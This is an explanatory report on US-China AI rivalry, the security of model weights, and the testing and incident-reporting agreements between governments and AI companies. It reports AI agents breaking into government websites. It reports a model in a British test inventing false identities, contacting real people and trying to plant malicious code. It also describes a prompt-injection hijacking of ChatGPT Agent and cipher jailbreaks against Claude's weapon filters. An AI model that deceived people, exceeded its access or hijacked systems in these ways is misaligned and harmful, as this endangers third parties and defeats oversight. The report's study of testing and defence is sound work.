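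These contracts show that China wants military AI, but not that it is racing towards superintelligence or that its army directs what DeepSeek or Moonshot builds. They do justify American efforts to find out what China can do. The American military buys from AI companies too. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards worth up to $200 million each.

### Which countries are on the liberal side?

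Good evidence supports the fear that AI helps authoritarian governments. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) compared almost 3 million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with records of 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020. Local governments bought more facial-recognition technology in the months after unrest.

The researchers used weather to test whether the technology then suppressed protests, because some weather makes people more likely to gather outdoors and governments can't control it. The more facial recognition a place had already bought, the less unrest such weather led to. The companies also benefited. In the two years after winning a government contract, they produced about 49 percent more software than before, including products for ordinary customers.

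So repression and innovation may reinforce each other, contrary to the idea that dictatorships are bound to fall behind. But the study deals with cameras rather than the most advanced general-purpose models, and its records of unrest come from news reports in a country that censors the news.

The same researchers' *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023) found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import surveillance AI from China. American exports showed no such pattern, though American companies were the second-largest exporters of facial recognition, with 128 deals to China's 201.

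American policy doesn't always separate liberal from authoritarian states. In May 2025 Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI and other American companies would help build a data centre. In November the Commerce Department allowed state-backed companies in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each. Both countries are monarchies where voters can't remove the ruler. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, gave the Emirates 18 points out of 100 in its 2025 report and Saudi Arabia 9, the same as China.

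Officials defend these deals by arguing that Gulf governments would otherwise buy from China and that American suppliers can attach security conditions. The deals may be a sensible way to limit China's influence, but they put powerful AI infrastructure in authoritarian countries, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of keeping such technology away from authoritarian governments.

The United States has also become a less secure example of a liberal state. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that measures democracy, stopped classifying it as a liberal democracy in its 2026 report, for the first time in more than 50 years. V-Dem still counts it as a democracy because it holds competitive elections. Defenders of the contest argument can fairly say that American voters, courts and newspapers restrain their government in ways that have no equivalent in China. But if those restraints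 weaken, an American lead provides less assurance about how anyone will use AI.

### How talk of a race can start one

Political scientists call it a security dilemma when one country arms itself for protection, its rival sees a threat and does the same, and both end up less safe. AI makes this worse because outsiders can't easily tell a defensive project from an offensive one. A country might use the same model to find flaws in its own software or in someone else's.

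In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, the Los Alamos researchers Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) point to a "tight integration" between Chinese AI companies and the army. They want closer partnerships between American companies and national security agencies. Chinese officers can make the same argument about the United States. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research cited by Patell and Guest (2026) in *Demonstrating Restraint*. A Chinese planner who holds this view is unlikely to abandon it after reading that the NSA tests unreleased American models.

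In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that Americans declared a race to superintelligence without good evidence that China's leaders had joined it, and that their talk could persuade China to do so. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri makes a related objection to using China as a reason to drop regulation.

The competition has sources beyond American speeches. China has wanted to lead the world in AI since at least 2017, when its government set 2030 as the target, and American limits on chip exports gave it a concrete reason to make its own chips. Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning is strongest on superintelligence, because Beijing has committed much less clearly to building it.

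Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, criticise the race from the opposite direction. They accept, for the sake of argument, that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate all the others, and argue that the greater this advantage is, the more dangerous the race becomes. China would have a strong reason to stop the United States by sabotage or war before it succeeded, and both countries would be tempted to neglect safety. Even a successful American project could leave a handful of people with more power than elections and courts could control.

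They conclude that the two governments are in a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back if it were confident that the other would too. Aschenbrenner would answer that neither can be confident of that while the race is close. Much depends on whether inspectors could detect a secret project, perhaps by watching for the large data centres it would need. If they couldn't, a government might rationally keep racing even though it wished nobody had started.

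### A race in numbers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) presents a simple model of this pressure. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins.

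A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. The greater the enmity between two teams, the less each values the other's safe victory, which is worth 0.5 at an enmity of 0.5 and nothing at total enmity.

Take a case with two teams that know each other's skill. The leader is ahead by 0.3, and the enmity is 0.5.

1. The leader would like to choose a safety level of 0.8.
2. If the follower accepts defeat, it can expect 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.
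3. If it cuts its own safety to just under 0.5, it wins and can expect almost 0.5. It therefore takes the risk.
4. The leader foresees this and cuts its safety to 0.6. The follower now expects 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 from losing and slightly less than 0.3 from winning, so it stops trying to overtake.
5. The leader wins, with a 40 percent chance of disaster.

In this case the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Total enmity would raise the chance of disaster to 70 percent. If the lead doubled to 0.6, or the enmity fell to 0.3, the leader would be completely safe. The model therefore gives some support both to people who want a bigger lead and to those who want better relations with China. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that adding teams can increase the danger, which matters for the United States because it has several frontier developers.

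The model's assumptions are very restrictive: there is only one prize, safety always slows a team down, and teams cannot make agreements or steal from each other. It also assumes that the leader's progress does not help the follower, whereas Chinese companies seem to learn a great deal from American AI models. If the follower does learn from the leader, slowing down the leader would slow the follower too, so the leader could choose more safety than the model allows.

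### Reassuring a rival

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could lower the enmity. They mainly worry about "trampling", their word for an American government using powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. A rival that expected this might start a war to prevent it. The United States could promise restraint, but the promise would have to be believable.

A president could make a promise to respect other countries' sovereignty more believable by making it publicly, because breaking it would then damage America's reputation. But a government that expects to dominate the world may not care much about its reputation, and a sincere president may have an insincere successor. Patell and Guest therefore also consider measures that would make violating other countries' sovereignty very difficult or even impossible. Their practical options include writing respect for sovereignty into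 the documents that govern how AI models behave, changing how officials use AI internally, and reforming the president's war powers. Their more speculative options depend on technology that does not yet exist.

They admit that none of this would probably reassure a rival that was certain the United States was about to gain overwhelming power and meant to use it. But real governments are much less certain. China may doubt such power is possible, or expect to catch up soon. Modest steps could then be enough to keep it from doing something desperate.

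The Chinese and American governments have begun talking about AI. Their officials held a dialogue on it during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Washington. Their summit ended without a formal AI agreement, though American officials had already announced plans for a line to report AI incidents (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

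On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the details of the incident channel were still unsettled that day.

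Bessent announced the next day that both leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. Neither government had explained how it would verify the other's compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Their dispute over AI chips also remained open. The presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

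An unwritten promise that nobody can check is a weak signal by Patell and Guest's standards. But the incident channel could be useful even without much trust. OpenAI's agents have already broken into Australian and American government websites. If such an agent got into a Chinese military network, a quick, believable explanation might stop Beijing from treating an accident as an attack.

### What the public prefers

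Americans generally want their country to be ahead in AI, but most would accept slower development to keep safety rules. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that favours American leadership in AI, surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025. Eighty percent said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, while 9 percent said it should develop AI as quickly as possible even if this meant fewer rules. About eight in ten also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

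That question didn't mention China. An earlier poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stronger regulation, came closer. In June 2024 it asked 1,040 Americans to choose between "a careful controlled approach" and moving as fast as possible to be "the first country to get extremely powerful AI". Three-quarters of Democrats and the same share of Republicans preferred the careful approach. But the question described that approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which made it hard to reject. People might answer differently if a pollster told them that safety rules would let China take the lead, or that the United States could test its models for several months and still be ahead.

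## What can AI companies not secure without government help?

AI companies can probably defend their models against criminals and dishonest employees with their own money and staff. Defending them against a foreign intelligence service that makes them a top priority is much harder, and requires secret information and legal powers that only governments have. This is a good reason for governments to help with a fairly small set of tasks, though many proposals go further.

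### The main threats

A state that steals a model's weights can use the model without paying the high cost of training it. RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words it reads and writes.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025, though it mentions other breaches at leading AI companies, such as an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently, and cites news stories about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. The lack of confirmed thefts isn't very reassuring, because many national security experts told RAND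 that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew about had never become public.

Spies can also work through a company's staff, and Gekker and colleagues describe two recent cases. In 2026 the US Justice Department announced the conviction of a former Google engineer who stole thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit, including hardware designs and software for training advanced AI. North Korean operatives have obtained remote IT jobs in the United States with stolen identities and AI-generated pictures. Some used "laptop farms", where accomplices keep company laptops running in the United States so that the operatives can log in from abroad.

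The Google engineer took know-how rather than weights, and know-how is harder to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways to steal it and notes that a useful research idea can escape in a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at a screen. The main remedy it proposes is compartmentalisation, where each employee learns only the part of a method they need. Protection against the most capable states could also require isolated buildings and restrictions on remote work and travel. Many researchers would dislike these conditions, and some might leave.

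Saboteurs could corrupt training data, tamper with software or physically attack a data centre. The Hoover Institution essay notes that data centres are easy to find, and that enemies will have more reason to attack them as they become more important. Cutting a building off from the internet doesn't make it safe. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear site that had no internet connection.

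A developer can limit the number of questions from each account to hinder distillation, but a determined rival can open more accounts. Companies would detect more distillation if they shared information about suspicious customers. Gekker and colleagues say that competition law may discourage such exchanges, so the most useful government help here might be to clarify what competitors can legally tell each other.

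The last threat is that criminals and hostile states can use AI to attack everybody else, including hospitals, banks and government offices. A developer can close attackers' accounts, but it can't cut off attackers who run an open-weight model themselves. According to the Hoover Institution, by December 2024 criminals could already find versions of Meta's Llama 2 on the dark web with the safeguards removed, which they could use to write malicious code.

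### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It identified 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in, and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. It then defined five security levels, each named for the strongest kind of attack a system at that level could probably stop. Every level includes all the measures in the levels below it.

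| Level | Attacks it can probably stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try many targets at random | Multifactor login, access logs, basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Far fewer people with access, software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of defence |
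| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

At SL3, the company must start assuming that the attacker is already inside, either as an employee or with an employee's password. At SL4, it must also stop trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at critical points, because leading states know about software flaws that nobody has reported. SL4 is meant to protect against operations that such states can carry out more than 100 times a year, and SL5 against the handful they care about most.

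One of these measures limits how fast data can leave the hardware. If a model's weights took up two terabytes and the limit were one megabyte per second (both invented numbers), a thief would need about 23 days to copy them all, which would give the security team time to notice. Some of the experts thought this an extremely useful defence. Others thought it would fail to stop thieves and would seriously interfere with legitimate work.

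The experts disagreed even more about the top levels. Some believed SL3 was enough to stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They agreed much more on basic security and on the promise of confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it. That technology wasn't ready for commercial use in mid-2024.

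RAND's security levels cover only the theft or copying of model weights. A developer could reach a high level, such as SL4, and still be vulnerable to sabotage or sell access to a customer who misuses its model.

### How secure the developers are now

The public knows what security some developers have promised, but much less about how well their defenses would withstand an attack. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some have committed to protecting their model weights against criminal syndicates and insiders (roughly SL3), while others have made no public commitment.

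Even a serious security commitment can leave out the most dangerous attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's policy at the time, which the company has since rewritten. The policy covered criminal gangs, corporate spies and employees, but covered state-sponsored hackers only when they used broad, untargeted techniques. It therefore didn't cover a foreign agency that designed an operation specifically to break into Anthropic. Anthropic expected to need protection against states later, especially if AI progress sped up dramatically.

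Some practices fall short of even SL2. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers still sometimes keep weights on researchers' own laptops, but expected this to become less common.

Gekker and colleagues estimate that companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money, and that SL5 would take at least five years with active support from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit group that brings together engineers from AI developers, government specialists and data centre companies. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has a more ambitious timetable. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding they need it. On either timetable, companies will probably release several more generations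 of models before any of them has SL5.

### What only a government can supply

A company can hire excellent security engineers, but it can't intercept a foreign spy agency's messages or recruit an informant inside it. A government that has done so might know which employee or supplier the spies plan to use. It can warn the company only if someone there is allowed to receive the warning, and it may leave out details to protect its source. Government hackers can also test a company's defences with techniques that private testers don't have.

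Governments can also investigate people more thoroughly than companies can. An ordinary employer typically checks an applicant's criminal record and previous jobs. A US security clearance investigation also looks into debts, foreign contacts, drug use, mental health treatment and social media, sometimes with a polygraph test. This might identify an engineer who would be easy to bribe or blackmail, but it would also give the state a lot of private information about people who have never applied for a government job, and it could put off the foreign researchers American AI depends on. Gekker and colleagues mention a lighter alternative, in which officials check for links to foreign intelligence without issuing a full clearance.

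Only a government can credibly threaten another state with sanctions or diplomatic consequences for stealing model weights. Gekker and colleagues propose a detailed and largely secret policy for officials, with a short public statement to warn adversaries. They acknowledge that the United States can usually work out who carried out a major cyberattack but often struggles to prove it publicly. They also recognise that calling AI models strategic assets could draw attention to how valuable and vulnerable they are. At most, they hope to make attacks less frequent and less severe.

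Some safety tests require secret knowledge of weapons. A company can't check whether its model gives correct advice on building a nuclear weapon if the correct answer is classified. Government scientists can run the test and tell the company how serious the problem is without revealing the answer.

Relying on governments for security has its own risks, though. RAND's examples of organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches include several US intelligence agencies. If officials keep a list of weaknesses in a company's defences, spies could steal it from the government as well as from the company. In defining its security levels, RAND also mostly assumes a foreign attacker working in secret. A developer that relies on its own government to vet its staff and guard its buildings would have little protection if that government decided to take the model weights.

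### What an enemy could build

The Hoover Institution essay recommends finding out what enemies could do with frontier AI, which takes more than testing American products. Even perfect tests of ChatGPT would reveal little about a system that a hostile state could train on military data, without safeguards, for a purpose no commercial product would serve.

Zelikow and his co-authors want governments and companies to build some dangerous models themselves, study them and develop countermeasures. They compare this to vaccine research, in which scientists handle deadly pathogens in very secure laboratories. Companies are unlikely to do the work alone because it probably wouldn't make money.

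This argument for government research is convincing, but the research would carry serious risks. A model trained to cause harm would be especially dangerous if stolen, and according to the essay, the work would probably need SL5 protection, which doesn't exist yet. A rival that discovered the programme might also doubt that it was defensive.

The essay proposes limits on the partnership. Civilian testing institutes would remain in charge, with the United States and Britain at the centre of a wider coalition, and the testers would be separate from the regulators. Companies could not use government support to gain an unfair advantage over competitors, and officials would avoid relying on nationalisation or blunt coercion. The essay notes, however, that the president can already make companies take part under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets him direct private industry for national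 defence. Trump's June 2026 order departs from the civilian model by giving the NSA a leading role.

### What experts would do first

Gekker and colleagues tried to rank the most important work in AI security. They sent 30 interview invitations, held five interviews and drew up a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen experts then met at a workshop, added their own ideas and scored each project for importance. Seven came from industry, four from government and three from civil society. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take.

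In the experts' scores for importance, a national deterrence strategy came first, sharing information about threats and incidents came second, and public-private partnerships came sixth. The exact order means little, because one expert changing a 4 to a 5 on the five-point scale would have been enough to move the fifth project to first place. The researchers counted a 4 as 10 and a 5 as 100, and no more than 14 people gave scores, so that one change would have raised a project's average by at least six points.

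The researchers also calculated cost-effectiveness by dividing importance by effort and by one plus the number of existing projects. On this measure, the deterrence strategy scored 0.18 and partnerships 0.17, while a free online library of security tools and guidance scored 2.29. The library scored low for importance, but it would be easy to set up. The experts evidently thought some of the most valuable things a government could do would also be among the hardest.

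The contributors' commercial interests may have influenced the study in ways that are hard to detect. Irregular, which sells security testing, helped design the interviews and the workshop, and two of the authors co-founded the company and own shares in it. RAND gave the full disclosure to reviewers who had no financial stake in the recommendations and asked them whether the method could favour Irregular or the other interested parties. A deterrence strategy would bring Irregular little direct business, but the company could profit from new specifications for security testing, which ranked second for cost-effectiveness.

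The experts in this field are also a small, connected group. Sella Nevo of RAND worked on the 2024 security levels, *AI Security Priorities* and the study of algorithmic insights. Dan Lahav, a co-founder of Irregular, worked on the first two. Jason Matheny co-wrote both the Hoover essay and an earlier version of RAND's report on weights, and the essay cites RAND researchers for its claim that SL5 needs government help. They may well be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected groups would be.

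### Who should pay?

A company's interest in security can differ greatly from the public's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a security measure costs $100 million a year and cuts the yearly risk of theft from 10 percent to 5 percent.

1. A theft would cost the company $1 billion. The measure saves it 5 percent of that on average, or $50 million a year, which is less than it costs.
2. The theft would also cost the public $10 billion, perhaps through cyberattacks with the stolen model. The total loss would be $11 billion, so the measure saves $550 million a year in all.
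3. After paying for the measure, the country as a whole is $450 million better off, but a company that considers only its own losses won't buy it.

A subsidy of slightly more than $50 million a year would change the company's decision. A law requiring the measure would provide the same protection at no direct cost to taxpayers, and a law making the company pay for the public's losses might do the same.

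In this example, the measure is worth buying only if a theft would cost the public more than $1 billion. Nobody knows the real figure, and companies that hope for a subsidy have an incentive to overestimate it.

### Would security rules be enough?

Critics of partnerships can accept this economic argument and still say that the government should regulate instead. It could require every frontier developer to reach SL3 or SL4, and could send inspectors to check. No company could then save money by being less careful than its rivals, and the public could read the rules. If the estimates by Gekker and colleagues are right, developers could meet this requirement within about three years without public money.

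Supporters of partnerships reply that regulating companies doesn't give them access to classified information. SL5 also requires counterintelligence support and may require secure government sites. Officials who have never worked with developers might write rules that are impossible to follow, or whose cost to small companies far exceeds their benefit.

These replies are strong for SL5 but much weaker for the levels below it. Regulation could cover ordinary security, and agencies could provide warnings and specialist tests to any developer that needed them, without forming a partnership.

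### When a similar model will soon be free

Protecting weights may also seem pointless when open-weight models are only about four months behind the best ones. If this short lag reduced the public loss in the example from $10 billion to $500 million, the security measure would save only $75 million a year and would no longer be worth $100 million.

Defenders of strict security reply that even a four-month gap gives potential victims time to fix their software, and that better protection against theft and distillation could lengthen that gap. The makers of open-weight models may also stop publishing their best ones, especially if their governments start to see these models as military assets.

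The Hoover Institution essay goes further, proposing a presumption against releasing any frontier model's weights until independent experts have tested it. An American rule wouldn't bind Chinese companies, and it could deprive outside researchers of models to study. If dangerous models spread anyway, according to the essay, governments will have even more need to understand them and develop countermeasures. That is a good reason to study threats and warn potential victims, but it does little to justify spending billions on guarding a model whose equivalent will soon be free.

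### When the companies' own agents cause the damage

OpenAI and Anthropic needed better control over what their own software could reach to stop their agents from interfering with government websites in 2026, and secret intelligence about China would not have helped. At the workshop run by Gekker and colleagues, rules for what AI agents may do ranked third in importance, ahead of public-private partnerships.

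Supporters of cooperation can fairly reply that many defences against spies also help contain AI models. An isolated network and a limit on outgoing data make it harder for a spy to steal a model and for a model to copy itself elsewhere. Governments can also help investigate these incidents, since they hold the records of what happened on their own computers. But the incidents are an argument for inspection as well as assistance. A developer that asks the state for protection against spies should also have to show that it can control its own agents.

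## What have governments and companies agreed, and has it worked?

Most agreements between the US government and AI companies are voluntary, and no federal law requires developers to report a dangerous incident. Joint testing has found serious flaws, and companies have fixed some of them. Incident reporting has worked much less well. In 2026, governments learned that AI agents had entered their websites only weeks or months afterward, and OpenAI missed some of its own agents' intrusions until outside researchers found them.

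| Arrangement | Who takes part | What companies provide | Is it compulsory? | If a company breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, xAI | Access to models, often before release | No | No legal penalty |
| UK AISI testing | Leading developers, mostly American | Access to models, often before release | No | No legal penalty |
| EU AI Act | Makers of the most powerful models offered in the EU | Risk assessments, incident reports, protection for weights | Yes | Fines, or an order to withdraw the model |
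| White House accord | Six American companies | Internal controls, audits, board oversight | No | No stated penalty |
| Super Intelligence Force reporting | American developers | Early warning of breaches and other incidents | Officials say yes, without a federal law behind them | Unspecified consequences |

### Testing agreements and the European alternative

CAISI's predecessor signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The agreements gave government evaluators access to major new models before and after release. Evaluators sometimes test a version with some safeguards switched off to measure what the model could do for an attacker. They tell the developer what they found, but the developer decides whether to release the model.

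UK AISI works in much the same way, and no British law gives it a right to see a model. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* puts its budget at nearly $90 million and CAISI's at $15 million, which is higher than the Associated Press' figure for CAISI. It also cites a count of 59 notable models from American developers in 2025 and one from a British developer. Despite its larger budget, UK AISI therefore depends almost entirely on the goodwill of foreign companies.

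The European Union relies on law. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model and its hardware against attack, and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission power to enforce them with fines from August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

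Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which sets deadlines for a first incident report. A developer has two days to report that its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights. Both periods start when the company becomes aware of the model's involvement, so the deadlines don't make a careless company notice sooner.

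### What the White House accord contains

The accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026 is only 308 words long, by the Associated Press' count. Its core is four "layers of controls and audits". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the wording.

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended, during training and use. It pays particular attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
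2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator carries out its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both the internal and external teams and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet to develop common standards. The text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, and commits the companies to the steps whether or not that happens.

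This structure resembles financial auditing, in which a company pays an outside firm to check its accounts and a board committee reviews the results. The model is sensible, but financial auditors follow detailed accounting standards, and a regulator can punish them for bad work. The accord has no equivalent standards or regulator. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor and method.

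The accord also does not require companies to inform outsiders. According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, no public authority receives the audit reports, and Delo notes that there is no deadline for reporting a problem to a regulator. If an agent broke into a hospital's computers, its developer would arguably have broken the first promise, but nobody is responsible for deciding whether it had. House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies that broke the agreement would face "consequences", but he did not specify any.

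The companies had a large part in writing these terms. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg circulated the draft after discussing regulation with Johnson, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support, according to ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026). Zuckerberg called the accord a significant positive step. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, told the Associated Press that the accord lacks the specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports that the companies' 2023 promises to Biden had included. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law".

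The accord became somewhat more concrete on 3 December, when officials met the signatories to discuss putting it into practice. CNA reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would aim to hold the first board committee reviews by then. In February, journalists and legislators will be able to ask each company who its auditor is and whether its committee has met, but they won't be able to tell from the answers whether the controls work.

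### Which companies signed?

Three published lists of the signatories include the same six companies, but they use different names for Elon Musk's AI business because its name changed. The Associated Press lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. The Western Journal has xAI in place of SpaceXAI, and the White House's statement of 3 December has SpaceX.

The guest list for the White House lunch was longer than the list of signatories. Görgen counts about 20 executives and investors, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Palantir's Alex Karp, whose companies are not among the signatories. Microsoft does cooperate with the government through a testing agreement with CAISI. The makers of China's open-weight models are also not among the signatories, and Americans can use those models without any of the accord's controls.

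### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press.

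The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). That began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle advanced AI. The Force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models.

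Michael is to design a system for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

The Force's leaders have nevertheless told companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification". They call reporting a national security duty, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* found no explanation of how they would monitor compliance or punish companies that don't report. The day after the Force's first meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA published practices for handling incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes these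 practices as voluntary, so a company could reasonably be unsure what is mandatory.

Informal pressure can still work. These companies want government contracts and fear investigations, and Ferguson's agency is already investigating several of them. But such pressure depends on who holds office and which companies they press, and a smaller developer may not know what officials expect of it.

The administration may leave much of the detail to industry. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, says Clayton might let companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning such a body since July. Görgen reports that it could start work by early 2027 and that its jobs would include defining how companies report incidents.

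### The Justice Department's task force

Engadget reports that the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November, under Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, who both report to the attorney general. The memorandum establishing it is dated 13 October. According to the National Law Review (2026), the task force's duties include coordinating criminal and civil AI cases, recommending enforcement priorities, advising on legislation and acting as the department's contact with Clayton's group.

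The new unit will also take over the work of an AI task force that the department created in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court. The same officials will therefore pursue people who steal or misuse American AI and help remove state rules that its developers dislike.

When the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it before they open an AI investigation and again before they bring charges or settle. They don't appear to need its approval, but the National Law Review predicts that these notices will slow investigations and give companies' lawyers another place to make their case.

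A developer that reports an incident to Michael's system may also be giving evidence to prosecutors. Trump has said that the Justice Department and the FBI will deal with any regulatory problems, which gives companies a reason to consult lawyers before reporting to the government. The department plans guidance on how it will judge companies' compliance efforts, which could help if it rewards prompt reporting. Clayton's group has since urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a page on the website of the software vendor Emergent.

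### What joint testing has found

One of the clearest successes came from CAISI's testing of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser and other software for its user. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in the product. OpenAI's engineers first thought that attackers couldn't exploit them. CAISI then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which places new instructions in text that the agent reads, and the combined attack worked about half the time. A real attacker could have controlled the computer systems available to the agent during a session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

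Anthropic gave a similar account that month. CAISI and UK AISI had attacked the filters meant to stop its Claude models from helping with dangerous weapons. Some attacks disguised forbidden requests with ciphers, and one worked so broadly that Anthropic redesigned part of the system instead of patching it. These results are valuable, but the institutes tested both before and after launch, so some of the flaws may have reached customers before they were found.

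Finding a weakness doesn't always change a release. In November 2024 the British and American institutes published the results of joint tests on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released the previous month. Publicly known jailbreaks defeated the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. The institutes noted that other companies' models had the same weakness, which made it harder to argue for delaying only Anthropic's model.

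TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* reports that during a more recent British government test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented false identities, contacted real people and tried to add malicious code to a widely used open-source program. UK AISI called it the most serious documented case of AI deception. The evaluators learned something important, but the people the model contacted had not agreed to take part.

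Cooperation can also help warn everyone else. In early December 2026, three US government cyber bodies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography, the science of codes that protect data. According to *AI #197*, by the blogger thezvi, eight technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, joined the government in urging a rapid move to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The White House said AI companies' recent discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The public has to take that assessment largely on trust, because publishing the details could help attackers.

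These cases don't show how much safer the agreements have made AI. OpenAI and Anthropic chose which findings to describe, and CAISI has stopped publishing its own test reports. There is also no good comparison group, because most leading American developers have testing agreements and those without them differ in many other ways. Without its agreement, OpenAI might have found the ChatGPT Agent flaws itself a week later, or only after criminals had used them. A rise in the number of flaws found could mean better testers or worse models. One partial solution would be for a company to plant known flaws in a model and count how many the evaluators found.

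### When testing and repairs cause harm

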